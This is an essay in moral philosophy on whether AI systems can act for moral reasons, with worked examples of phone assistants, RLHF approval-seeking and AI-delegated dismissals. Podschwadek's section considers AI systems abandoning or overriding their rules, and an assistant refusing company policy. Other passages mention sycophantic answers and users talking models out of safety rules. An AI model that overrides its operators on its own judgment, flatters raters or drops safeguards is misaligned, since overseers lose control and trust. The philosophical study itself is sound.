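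The worry about empathy is partly about reliability, and a defender of output-only assessment can answer it with a good enough record. Semler's imaginary robot, which responds to moral reasons but feels nothing, would also avoid the dilemma if such a robot is possible and moral standing requires feeling. The defender can even use the worry about moral standing as an argument. If an assistant that cared about customers would have interests of its own, a phone company might do better to use System B, which can't be exploited.

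### A model trained on approval

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote before chatbots became widespread, but Semler applies a similar objection to language models in chapter 5 of her thesis. She denies that existing models have beliefs or desires, but for the sake of argument she considers Patrick Butlin's less demanding account, on which some systems can act for reasons without either. Suppose Brent learns that shaking one branch brings down three coconuts and shaking another brings down five. He comes to shake the second branch because it adds more to his total. On Butlin's account, a system that learns in this way, and can also look several steps ahead, acts for reasons.

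Semler argues that even if a chatbot acts for reasons in this sense, they aren't moral reasons. During RLHF, raters rank sexist answers low, and the model learns to avoid them. She compares it to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him, not because the joke is wrong. If the raters had ranked sexist answers highly, Semler says, the chatbot would produce them. At best it acts in accordance with moral reasons, and only as long as the raters' preferences agree with morality.

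But the man thinks about the women's reaction when he decides to keep quiet, whereas a chatbot normally receives no score when it answers a customer. As with the two phone assistants, we can't tell from the chatbot's training alone whether it is still trying to please raters or has learned to avoid demeaning people.

"If the raters had ranked sexist answers highly" is also ambiguous. Semler might mean that such rankings during training would have produced a different model. That is probably true, but many decent people would have had worse values if bigots had raised them, and it doesn't follow that they are decent only to please their parents. Semler might instead mean that the existing model would write sexist text if it expected its reader to approve. The model would then be like the man with the joke, but Semler would need to test it to show this.

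Semler anticipates the comparison with children. She agrees that they learn partly from praise and scolding, but says that they later become able to reflect critically on moral principles, and she doubts that pattern recognition and RLHF can give a model this ability. This argument is better because it concerns what the model can do now. But much of her evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, which failed at tasks such as multiplying long numbers. Models have since become far better at long chains of reasoning, so those failures no longer support a general doubt. In another study she cites, which is more relevant to approval, models often gave in when users challenged correct answers with invalid objections. They may have been trying to please the users or may have lacked confidence, and only experiments that vary approval separately from the facts can show which.

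Semler also considers training a model on a reward designed to capture morality. She doubts that anyone could design such a reward, and thinks that even if someone did, the model couldn't overcome its tendency to pursue reward the way children who learn honesty through praise can.

Her example of a robotic vacuum cleaner suggests a better test. The cleaner avoids bumping into people, but it isn't responding to the fact that they could get hurt, because it treats an ankle and a chair leg alike. One could test a chatbot the same way by asking it to tell a demeaning joke that raters tend to enjoy and a harmless one they tend to dislike, and seeing which it refuses to tell.

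Semler's standard is also stricter than Arpaly's. She cites Arpaly in saying that a moral agent must track the features that make acts right, but she also requires the agent to recognise those features as moral reasons. Huck doesn't, since he thinks morality requires him to turn Jim in. A chatbot that refused to tell a joke because it demeans women, without seeing this as a moral matter, would fail Semler's test but might pass Arpaly's. Semler could accept this, because she is asking what it takes to be a moral agent, not what earns credit for a single act.

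### Does anyone need the machine to earn credit?

A defender of output-only assessment could grant that System B has no moral reasons and ask why that should stop anyone from using it. Moral worth is a kind of credit, and a hospital doesn't need its infusion pumps to deserve credit. Similarly, Kant's shopkeeper gave the child the fair price she needed, whatever his motive.

This is a good reply when people only need the result, but sometimes they also want the result to come from a certain motive, as Mary might with her flowers. Suppose the phone company has overcharged a customer for a year, and its assistant refunds her and apologizes. The refund is worth the same whichever system sends it, but the apology is worth little unless someone regrets the overcharging.

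That someone could be a person at the company. More generally, defenders can say that the reasons that matter are those of the people who deploy a machine. Dombrovszki argues that because commanders bear responsibility in an army, it may be enough for them to give orders with the right intention. He adds that armies want weapons without a moral sense because such weapons follow directions precisely, and he calls the resemblance to a sociopath "not a bug, but a feature". *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems to which users offload it, and argues that even a system operating without human supervision can extend its users' will.

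Skerker and colleagues reply that when a sophisticated weapon selects its own targets, the officer who deployed it doesn't count as having targeted those people. They also argue against the idea that the weapon's designers really make the decision. If soldiers' rights depended on a relationship with designers, they argue, an elderly engineer could become a legitimate target because of an aircraft she helped design 30 years earlier.

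Whether the deployer's reasons are enough seems to depend on how much she leaves to the machine. An officer who sends a weapon against a column of tanks in an empty desert has a reason for attacking each tank. If she sends it into a town to look for enemy fighters, she has a reason for sending it but no view about whether it should fire on a particular man in a doorway.

Likewise, if the phone company chose raters who reward honesty because it thinks customers deserve the truth, it has a moral reason for telling them about cheaper plans, and System B carries out that policy. But a customer might ask whether she should keep paying for her ex-husband's phone while he looks for work, which nobody at the company has thought about. If System B answers by working out what raters would like, neither the company nor System B has a moral reason for the advice she gets.

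## The objection that the behaviour is not the machine's own

Some critics think System B no more gives advice than a parrot that squawks "take the cheaper plan" does. In their view, only agents can give advice, and the machine merely produced words, so it makes no sense to ask whether the assistant had a good reason for its advice about the ex-husband's phone.

The objection depends on what separates an action from something that merely happens. Critics usually rely on Davidson's causal account, now called the standard theory, which says that an event is an action only if the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way, not by a fluke. Those states must also make the action look reasonable to the agent. Most philosophers of action now think that an intention is more than a desire and a belief, the two states in Davidson's original version. A woman may want both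 to swim and to finish her report, and know how to do both, without yet intending to do either.

People also do things unintentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who alerts a burglar by turning on a light. Alerting him is still something she does, because she meant to turn on the light. So a machine that never does anything on purpose can't do anything by accident either, and everything it produces, however helpful, is mere behaviour.

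A defender of machine agency could argue that machines have "minimal agency", a weaker kind than the standard theory requires. According to the encyclopedia, beings with no mental representations might have it. But a bacterium that swims towards sugar may be an agent in this sense, and nobody gives it moral credit for swimming.

### Intentions borrowed from people

One form of the objection is that the intentions behind a computer's behaviour belong to the people who made it and use it. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), lists five conditions for an action that we can judge morally: the agent has mental states, including an intending to act; it does something outwardly; its mental states cause that behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can harm or help. Johnson thinks computers easily meet the last four, if we set aside the requirement that the states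 causing the behaviour be mental. A computer's internal states can cause it to switch off a life-support machine, for instance. But she denies that these states are mental, and says that even if they were, none would be an intending to act.

Johnson explains what is missing with an example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both may believe she is about to do something terrible, want to stop her and see a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't. According to Johnson, the difference is that John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom. She admits this freedom is somewhat mysterious.

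Unlike stones, computers are designed to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Johnson compares them to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better methods. Its designer and user may not know exactly how it works, but that only means they are taking a risk. In her view, the designer, program and user act together, and the program is never an agent by itself.

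This fits the landmine well. The soldier who laid it killed the child by doing something else on purpose, much as the woman alerted the burglar. The phone assistant is a harder case. The company intentionally put it to work answering questions, so perhaps the company unintentionally advised the customer about her ex-husband. But the company's intentions would explain the opposite advice equally well, so they don't explain why the assistant recommended that she stop paying. A reason for an action is supposed to explain why the agent did that and not something else. The company can be answerable for the advice even if the best explanation of its content lies inside the assistant.

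Johnson also concludes that computers can never be moral agents, which is more than her argument supports. She considers whether learning systems might be free because they are not fully deterministic, and replies that we can't know whether this resembles human freedom, but in that case we can't rule it out either. Many philosophers would also question her account of John and Jack. They think freedom is compatible with determinism, so they would expect some further difference between the men, such as Jack's fear of prison, to explain why only John fired.

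In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) builds on his earlier work with Johnson but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks a computer could act on its own reasons if its internal states caused its behaviour. Suppose a computer represents that Jones is at a certain location, that Jones is to be killed, and that it should use lethal force against him. Powers would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these representations caused it to kill Jones, but not if Jones died because an electrical surge flipped some switches. The theory of action treats people the same way, since Smith doesn't murder Jones if Smith trips and hits him with something he was carrying.

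One might reply that the computer's states are only its program, and that any meaning in them comes from the programmers. Powers accepts this about the words on a computer's screen, which have meaning for the people who read them. But he thinks a computer could also have internal states that are about things in the world and that emerge from its hardware and software. Looking for its reasons among the circuits would be a mistake, just as a man can't learn his reasons for behaving oddly from a brain scan. Powers can think of no evidence we could have that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it.

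This is a good answer to the claim that a programmed state can't belong to the computer. It gives weaker support to the claim that any computer has such states, because we have no such evidence about a pocket calculator either. Powers calls his account partly speculative and mostly describes computers that nobody had built in 2013.

### Does a language model believe anything?

Semler thinks a machine without consciousness could in principle be a moral agent, but she argues that existing systems aren't agents. In chapter 4 of her thesis, she tests them against two leading theories of what it is to have a mental state and concludes that they have no mental states under either.

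Interpretivism, the more generous theory, comes from Daniel Dennett, who describes three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we predict a volcano's behaviour from physical laws, and the design stance when we predict an alarm clock's behaviour from what its makers designed it to do. We take the intentional stance when we predict that Jamie will head for the avocados because she wants to make guacamole. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance captures real patterns in its behaviour that we would otherwise miss.

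It can't be enough that we are able to describe a system as having beliefs and desires, because people readily say that a triangle moving around a screen with some circles behind it is running away. But requiring that no other explanation exist would be too strict, because physics and biology might in principle explain everything Jamie does. Semler therefore asks whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system is useful for explaining its behaviour.

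Dennett thought it was obviously useful to treat a chess computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, because this makes its moves much easier to predict. Semler disagrees in the case of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. If a rule had changed after its training ended, AlphaZero would have kept breaking the new rule however often it lost. A human player would learn the new rule, so we can say that she has beliefs about the rules, but AlphaZero's training explains its mistakes better than such beliefs would.

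This shows that the intentional stance would sometimes mislead AlphaZero's opponent, but not that it would be useless to her. She can predict AlphaZero's next move better by asking which move a strong player would choose than by reading about its training. A man who can no longer form new memories might also keep breaking the new rule, but he would still want to win.

Semler's case against language models relies on behaviour that their training explains more easily than beliefs would. The models invent facts, and rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change their answers. Users can talk them out of their safety rules. In one set of experiments, models decoded a simple cipher better when the hidden message was a common phrase. In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot asked to regenerate its final answer might name a different object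 each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

Most of Semler's evidence here, like her evidence about moral reasons, comes from models of 2023 and 2024, and some of it is out of date. She mentions that models struggled to use tools such as calculators, but current agents use tools throughout long tasks. She also criticises chatbots for forgetting what they learn when a session ends. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, describe agents that store their experiences and commitments outside the model and use them in later decisions. An agent that could write down its object before the first question could keep to that object throughout a game of twenty questions.

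Other premises still hold. Developers usually freeze a model on release, and models make mistakes that no person would make. The same model can also play many characters, so it is unclear whose beliefs we would be describing. Semler compares ChatGPT with the actress Lupita Nyong'o, who behaves very differently in different films. We know from Nyong'o's interviews and the rest of her life that one person with stable beliefs plays all these roles, but we have no such evidence for ChatGPT. Semler considers the suggestion that each session produces a new agent, but rejects it as implausible and of little use for explaining anything.

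The problem is less serious for System B, because a phone assistant plays one role all day. Semler suggests that particular applications are better candidates for agency than the models underneath them. Suppose a manager wants to know what the assistant will tell customers about a tariff the company launched this morning. Knowing that it will produce likely next words doesn't help her, since that is true whatever it says. She can make a prediction if she assumes that it has read the tariff and wants to give the sort of answer raters like. Semler accepts that a finer-grained explanation doesn't rule out a higher-level one, just as a piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers striking strings. So predicting words doesn't prevent System B from wanting something.

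But under Dennett's theory, System B has only the desires that best predict its behaviour. If those include pleasing raters but not keeping customers from being misled, System B does act, though not for a moral reason.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most supporters of the standard theory also think that useful predictions are not enough and that an agent must really have internal states that represent the right things. Semler calls this kind of view representationalism, and her main doubt is whether a language model's internal states are about the world or only about words.

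She illustrates the doubt with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A brilliant octopus taps the telegraph line between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in the messages Jill and Adam send each other. It then cuts the line and impersonates Jill, successfully at first. But when Adam is in danger and asks how to make a weapon from the materials around him, the octopus can't help, because it has never encountered sticks or anything else on land.

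A modern chatbot would answer Adam easily, so we can't infer a model's limits from the octopus's, though this doesn't prove that the chatbot knows what a stick is. The octopus has read two people's messages, while a language model has read many descriptions of sticks by people who have held them. David Chalmers argues that a being that could think and use language, but had never had senses, could still refer to things in the world through other people's use of words. Semler replies that Chalmers assumes a being that can already think, which is what is in dispute about language models.

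The philosopher Patrick Butlin offers a reason to expect meaningful representations in some chatbots. A medical chatbot's job is to work out what is wrong with a patient, and it would most likely do that by representing the patient's symptoms. Semler answers that neither evolution nor training always finds the best design. People can choke, for example, because food and air share a passage. If a model can do well by memorizing and using shortcuts, she sees no reason to expect anything more sophisticated. Her reply is reasonable for easy tasks, but it gets weaker as models succeed at harder ones, where fewer shortcuts work. She also says that the burden of proof is on those who claim that models represent the world. The studies she discusses are small. In one, GPT-4 judged unusual objects much as people did, but the researchers tested only mops, pencils and whistles.

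### Saying something and being committed to it

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't be morally responsible because they lack two things that commitment requires. The first is intrinsic intentionality, which means that a state is about something for the system itself, and not only for people who interpret it. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that reads 22°C on a freezing day is just broken. The second is the ability to treat an action as one's own, as when someone recognises that she failed to keep a promise she had intended to keep.

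Keshet thinks a language model is like a thermometer. The model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking them, without having to reconcile the two. It usually picks each fragment of text at random, favouring the likelier ones. He says this isn't choosing, because randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author.

He is right about randomness, but this doesn't settle whether the model chooses. The developers could remove the random step and have the model always use the most likely fragment. Whatever then explained the output would also explain why some outputs were more likely than others with the random step in place. So a model's reasons, if it has any, would have to affect the probabilities rather than the random draw.

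Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes a model that learns to predict human text and says sampling plays no part in its training. That is true of the first stage, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers. If the reward depends on whether a calculation is correct, the model is no longer learning only which words usually follow which. This doesn't give the model commitments, but it removes one of his reasons for thinking it can't have any.

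Keshet replies to the intentional stance that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to it. Dennett would deny that there is any further fact about meaning, so neither side is likely to persuade the other. Keshet's reply to functionalism, that matching inputs and outputs don't establish intrinsic meaning, is less successful because functionalists also care about the states in between. A functionalist could accept his requirement of commitment and ask what role a commitment plays in an agent that has one.

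Yoshizawa and Kanai propose an experiment that would help to answer this. They would test whether a commitment that an agent made in an earlier interaction still affects its choices when nobody tells it to honour the commitment and doing so means giving something up. They would then remove the commitment and see whether the choices change. Suppose an assistant promises a customer in March that it will check her bill in June. An assistant that only follows current instructions would have no reason to check it. If the assistant remembers and checks the bill in June, even though this delays a task that would earn it a better rating, it is doing some of what a person with a commitment does.

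Yoshizawa and Kanai expect many current agents with memory to pass basic versions of their tests. Passing wouldn't satisfy Keshet if he insists that the promise must mean something to the assistant in a way no experiment could detect, but it would count against his more specific claim that these systems never treat anything they have said as binding.

### Values that someone else installed

Engineers can respond to the objection that a machine lacks some ability by promising to add it to the next model. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by imagining a robot that already has consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on its values and keep those it thinks are supported by reasons. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible for what it does, because engineers gave it these capacities. They presented the argument at a conference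 in 2016 and developed it in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who argues that whether someone is autonomous depends partly on how she came to have her values. In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought hard about her life and decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as happy about it. They are psychological twins, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous.

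Brainwashed Beth still acts, though. When she sits down to write, her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her to do so in the ordinary way. The standard theory requires that these states be hers, but not that she acquired them properly. So if a robot is like Beth, it acts rather than merely behaves, but it lacks autonomy or responsibility.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the standard theory needs a stronger notion of ownership. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people can have desires they don't want to act on, as a reluctant addict does. David Velleman argued that when someone disowns the motive that moves her, the theory leaves out her part in the action. Mele replied that she still takes part, but in a defective way. This debate doesn't help distinguish Beth from Ann, because Beth now fully approves of her love of work.

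In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) makes a similar argument about machines in general. He accepts that a machine may choose what to do, but argues that its designers have determined the beliefs and desires behind its choices. He thinks this puts the machine in the position of a covertly manipulated person.

The comparison comes from the debate about free will, where philosophers use manipulation arguments against the view that people can be free in a deterministic world:

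1. A person isn't responsible for an act if scientists secretly gave him the values that led to it, even if he reflected on those values and approved of them.
2. Ordinary causes, such as genes and upbringing, don't differ from the scientists in any way that matters to responsibility.
3. Therefore, if ordinary causes determine what people do, nobody is responsible.

Anyone who wants to excuse robots but hold people responsible has to reject the second premise and explain why engineering undermines responsibility more than upbringing does.

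Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier who raises his son like a tyrant. The son adopts his father's beliefs and values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable, thinks about what he has done, gives up nearly everything he believed, and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä find this change plausible for a man and ask whether we could even imagine it in a robot. We have to be able to, because the robot in their main argument can reflect on its values and change them.

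One possible difference is that the brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had. The soldier didn't do that to his son, who had no settled values when his upbringing began, and the engineers didn't do it to the robot. So this difference explains why Beth's case is disturbing, but it doesn't show that the robot is like her. Mele later described a goddess who designs a fertilised egg so that the man it becomes will do a particular thing thirty years later. She doesn't override any values either, and philosophers disagree about whether the man is responsible for what he does.

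Another possible difference is control. A goddess can arrange exactly what a man will do, but a father can't, and his son may turn out to hate war. Language models are closer to the son. Their developers can't simply write a value into them. They have to test a model to find out what its training has taught it, which is sometimes not what they wanted.

After training, however, a developer can restore a model to an earlier state, which a parent cannot do to a child. If the mercenary's father could have done this whenever his son began to have doubts, we would hesitate to say that the son lived by his own values, however he first acquired them. Hakli and Mäkelä think that groups such as companies are not responsible in their own right partly because their members always control them, and that robots differ because at some point they operate without continuous human control. A model that its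 developer can retrain or replace at any time is more like a group in this respect. The developer's continuing control therefore seems a better reason to doubt the model's autonomy than the fact that someone designed it.

Yoshizawa and Kanai reject the appeal to origins more directly. They argue that the origin of an agent's goals doesn't by itself decide whether those goals have become its own. That depends on whether the agent keeps its commitments and revises them in response to reasons, instead of merely following instructions. By this test, the mercenary's values could have been his own both before and after he changed his mind. Beth might also pass it a few years after the brainwashing.

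This doesn't refute Mele. Yoshizawa and Kanai mainly ask whether an AI has interests that could matter morally, not whether it deserves praise or blame. They define a functional self by its present memories, beliefs and goals and by what these do, so history is irrelevant by definition. They also accept that history can matter in judging how an intervention affected an earlier self. Someone could therefore agree that the new values are Beth's own and still say that the dean wronged her, or that she deserves no credit for her hard work.

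The test also applies to System B. If it keeps trying to please raters without being told to, and changes how it does so as it learns more about them, pleasing raters may have become its own goal. That would answer the objection that it only expresses its makers' views, but it wouldn't be good for the customer.

### An agent that could refuse

In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, Podschwadek (2017) argues that a machine whose good conduct was fully its own would also have to be able to act immorally. He is responding to Allen, Varner and Zinser's idea that builders of artificial moral agents should ultimately aim for a morally praiseworthy one.

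Podschwadek gives the example of MU14, a maintenance robot at a military base. Frank, a co-worker, is standing in a doorway and won't let it through. MU14 has a built-in taser and believes that shocking Frank would clear the way, but it also believes that shocking him would be wrong. If it held back only because it feared punishment, it would deserve no more credit than Kant's shopkeeper. To deserve praise, according to Podschwadek, it must endorse its moral judgment, which requires a third belief, that it should accept the judgment and let it override its plan.

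Podschwadek thinks that an agent that can endorse a rule can also stop endorsing it. A clever robot might soon find a reason to stop, because our moral rules sometimes conflict and don't cover every case. It might then improve the rules, give a little more weight to other considerations, or conclude that the rules aren't worth following. This wouldn't be a malfunction, since the ability to assess its rules is what made the robot a candidate for praise.

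A robot that can rethink its moral rules might give up on morality, which gives a manufacturer a reason not to build one, though Podschwadek leaves open whether anyone should. Suppose a robot with fixed rules performs 10,000 tasks a year and makes 100 serious mistakes, all in situations that the rules don't cover. A robot that can rethink its rules makes only 30, unless it gives up on morality, in which case it makes 4,000. The second robot makes fewer serious mistakes on average only if the chance that it gives up is below about 1.8%. A government might require engineers to build robots that can't question their moral rules but can think freely about everything else. Such a robot would be good only "in the sense that a sharp knife is a good knife", and Podschwadek suspects that building one might be technically impossible.

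His argument is less worrying if being able to act immorally doesn't mean being at all likely to. Dennett discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said when he defied the Church that he could do no other. Luther wasn't asking to be excused, and his admirers don't think less of him for having had no real alternative. Someone who has examined her reasons for honesty so thoroughly that she would never lie for money seems to deserve more credit for this. A robot could be like her if it would give up a rule only for a good reason. But its makers would have to know that before they released it, and trust its judgment about which reasons were good.

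A machine that can't question its norms can be unsafe, depending on who controls it. Suppose a phone company decides that its AI assistants must stop mentioning cheaper plans. An assistant whose only norm is to follow company policy will stop at once. One that has adopted honesty as its own norm might refuse, so customers have a good reason to want it and the company has a good reason to choose a different one.

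## Whether a moral decision must be made by a moral agent

A company that trusted its phone assistant might let a similar system decide which employees to dismiss. Many people would object because the system might make mistakes. In chapter 6 of her thesis, Semler assumes that the machine decides as well as a person would, and argues that leaving the decision to it can still be wrong. If she is right, output-only assessment leaves something out even when the outputs are as good as anyone could want.

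### Camilla's three options

Camilla is an executive who must dismiss one of two employees because of budget cuts. They have different strengths and weaknesses, so comparing them fairly will take time and moral judgment. But there is a right answer, because the reasons for dismissing one of them are stronger. Camilla doesn't have time to work it out, and company policy allows her to delegate the decision. She could flip a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use the company's AI system, which can read all the relevant files.

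The coin would often pick the wrong person, and it couldn't give a reason. The assistant manager reliably gets such decisions right and can explain them, and by stipulation the AI does too. Semler even supposes that both would choose the person Camilla would have chosen, and would give her good reasons for it. Someone who cares only about outputs should therefore be indifferent between the assistant manager and the AI.

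Semler thinks Camilla does something wrong if she uses the AI. The assistant manager's selection would be a moral action, but the AI's would be mere behaviour, since Semler denies that present AI systems have beliefs or intentions. Camilla would be replacing what should have been a moral action with something that isn't an action. Semler gives one argument about how this affects the employee and another about how it affects the people who delegate.

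### Harming and wronging

Suppose Fabiana loses her job and thinks her colleague should have gone instead. Losing her livelihood harms her, whoever made the choice. But wronging someone means violating her rights or failing in a duty to her, and only moral agents have duties. A robotic vacuum cleaner that bumps into a child may hurt him, but it doesn't wrong him. Likewise, the AI could only harm Fabiana, while the assistant manager could also wrong her by choosing her unfairly.

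Semler draws on the philosopher Linda Eggert, who describes a "bad luck approach" that treats being hurt by an autonomous machine as morally like being struck by lightning. Eggert finds this unsatisfying because the victim's rights should still determine whether a harm was permissible, even if the harm was automated. She concludes that the rules for autonomous machines should differ from the rules for people. Semler goes further and concludes that deploying such a machine can itself be wrong.

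Semler uses the example of Marcel to explain why Fabiana would want a decision-maker who could wrong her. Marcel can't demand anything from the wind if it knocks him over, but if an angry passer-by pushes him over, he can demand an apology, compensation, and an acknowledgement that the man treated him unjustly. Fabiana could make similar demands of the assistant manager. If the AI chose her, according to Semler, she has no complaint to make, not just nobody to complain to, because nobody failed in a duty to her by choosing her.

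One could reply that Fabiana is better off this way, since she might prefer a harmful mistake to a harmful injustice, just as Marcel might prefer a broken arm from the wind to one from an attacker. Semler thinks this reply misses the point of having rights. If the whole firm went bankrupt, everyone would lose their jobs, but the firm would still have respected their rights. A machine that can't violate Fabiana's right to a fair decision can't respect it either, so the right becomes pointless. Semler compares this to promises. Someone who never makes a promise will never break one, but the people around him miss out on something valuable.

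But Fabiana's right is a claim on her employer, and an employer can respect someone's rights by using things that have no duties. A tenant may have a right to a safe boiler. The boiler can neither respect nor violate that right, but the landlord can respect it by installing a good boiler and having it serviced, so the right isn't pointless. Camilla could similarly respect Fabiana's right by using a system that decides fairly and by checking its work. Semler could answer that a decision is fair only if an agent makes it, but that would assume what she set out to show.

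It's also hard to see what Fabiana has lost in the example. The AI and the assistant manager are both assumed to make the right choice, so he wouldn't have wronged her either. At most, she loses the chance to accuse him of wronging her. If he had made an honest mistake after careful thought, philosophers could disagree about whether he had wronged her or only harmed her. In practice, the AI and the manager would rarely be equally reliable, and a company would have to weigh this loss against any difference in their errors, as the housing office did. Semler doesn't say how many mistaken dismissals would be worth accepting to avoid the loss.

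### Did Camilla do it?

A simpler reply is that Camilla wronged Fabiana. Semler accepts that she may have, but says this misidentifies Fabiana's grievance, which is that she lost her job when her colleague should have lost his. If Camilla wronged Fabiana, she did so by leaving the choice to an algorithm, which is a different and less direct complaint. Extending responsibility to the system's developers wouldn't help, because they didn't choose Fabiana either.

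This depends on who dismisses Fabiana. Semler notes that nobody can literally delegate a decision to a coin, and that Camilla would be committing herself to act on the result. Semler says the distinction doesn't affect her argument, but it seems to matter here. If Camilla flips a coin and then dismisses Fabiana, Fabiana can complain not only about the coin flip but also that Camilla dismissed her when there were better reasons to dismiss someone else. She can make the same complaint if Camilla acts on the AI's choice, because dismissing her was Camilla's action even if selecting her was mere behaviour.

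What Camilla does before she signs the letter also matters. If she reads the AI's reasons and agrees with them, she dismisses Fabiana for those reasons, and Fabiana can dispute them with her. If she signs without reading them, she is like the officer who sends a weapon into a town without having any view about the man in the doorway. Semler's argument is strongest when no person acts between the machine's choice and its effect, as when the system itself stops Fabiana's salary and cancels her building pass. When Camilla has to sign, the argument gives her a good reason to read the file first, which takes less time than making the decision from scratch.

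Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do. So even if replacing a human's action with a machine's behaviour matters morally, it may not always count against the machine.

### A world with less moral action

In her other argument, Semler imagines a world where AI systems make moral decisions reliably and people have handed over all of theirs, doing little except setting up the systems. She calls this "Moral Shrinking" and thinks it would make the world worse, even if people took full responsibility for the results, because she considers moral action valuable for its own sake. People who avoid wronging each other by leaving every moral decision to machines would miss something, just as someone who avoids heartbreak by never having a relationship misses an important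 part of life.

Her other reasons concern consequences. People have to practise making moral decisions to stay good at it, so managers who have delegated every hard case for years may do badly when they have to decide one themselves. People might also become more isolated, since working out how to treat one another is one of the ways they connect.

A consequentialist can take these results seriously. Suppose an AI decides 200 dismissal cases a year for a large company. The company could have its managers decide 20 of them before seeing the AI's answer, so that they stay in practice and can notice if the AI starts to go wrong. If this prevents enough harm to justify the extra time, a consequentialist should support it. But if she thinks only people's welfare matters, she can't value moral action for its own sake. She would see nothing wrong with a world that had far less moral action if people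 were no worse off.

Semler doesn't think more moral action is always better, just as making 101 promises isn't necessarily better than making 100. This is sensible, but it makes the argument hard to use against Camilla, since one delegated dismissal may not make the world any worse. Semler replies that the difficulty of our moral decisions matters as well as their number, and that Camilla has swapped a hard decision for the easier one of whether to delegate. But she makes the same swap when she delegates to her assistant manager, and gets no more practice than if she had used the AI. Semler admits that these considerations might count against delegating moral decisions in general. The assistant manager does at least get the practice that Camilla misses, whereas nobody gets it if the AI decides. This is a better objection to always using the AI than to using it once.

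People may be quite willing to adopt such policies. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found that people were more willing to delegate a real moral decision to an AI than to another person, although earlier research had mostly found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Its two experiments had 5,639 participants in total. By default, a $5 donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, but participants could switch to a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. Before choosing, some participants could pass the decision to another participant, and others could pass it to an AI. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

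In the second experiment, participants rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people adjust their opinion of the AI to justify handing over responsibility. If so, a manager's confidence in a system may partly reflect her wish to avoid making the decision herself.

Delegation may also make people more selfish. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman studied people who decided how much money to transfer to someone else. Those who chose to involve an AI in the decision transferred significantly less. The more prosocial participants were more likely to involve the AI, which makes it less plausible that transfers were lower because selfish people chose the AI more often.

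### When delegation might be acceptable

Semler thinks people may delegate moral decisions when they keep enough of the difficult ones for themselves and little is at stake for those affected. For example, an AI calendar may have to decide whose meeting matters more, which is a slightly moral question, but nobody does wrong by using one. The affected person can also waive her claim. Fabiana might do so because she prefers the AI, or because she only cares about getting compensation if it makes a mistake, but Camilla can't do so for her.

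The people making a decision and the people affected by it may well differ on whether to use an AI. Hüholt and Szech describe a study by Freisinger and Schneider of a fictional layoff decision. People deciding on their own behalf were keener to delegate to an AI than people deciding on behalf of others, while those affected by the layoff tended to favour a human decision-maker. In interviews, people said they delegated mainly to relieve themselves of responsibility. Waivers also work badly when one decision affects several people. If Fabiana prefers the AI and her colleague wants a human, Camilla can't satisfy both.

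Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, defends delegation in some cases where the stakes are very high. He calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. For example, a doctor may have two patients, aged 80 and 50, and only enough time and equipment to save one. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Danaher thinks that her obligation to the other patient remains after she has decided. He thinks conflicting obligations are like conflicting desires in this respect. A man who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may still wish he had gone to New York. Conflicting beliefs are different, because a man who learns that his wedding was on a Saturday stops believing that it was on a Friday.

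People facing a tragic choice can deny that it is tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or pass it to someone else. Passing it on may only move the distress to that person. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. Danaher argues that delegating such choices to a machine causes less suffering, because the machine can make them without suffering itself. But people get this benefit only if they accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the outcome. Danaher thinks people should welcome some of these "responsibility gaps", which many writers on AI see as a problem to solve.

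One objection is that whoever delegates the choice is still responsible for the outcome. If a hospital's managers let a machine allocate their budget, it seems they should answer for the allocation just as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. The farmers chose to use an arbitrator but didn't choose where the boundary would go. He also argues that blaming anyone for a tragic choice is often unfair.

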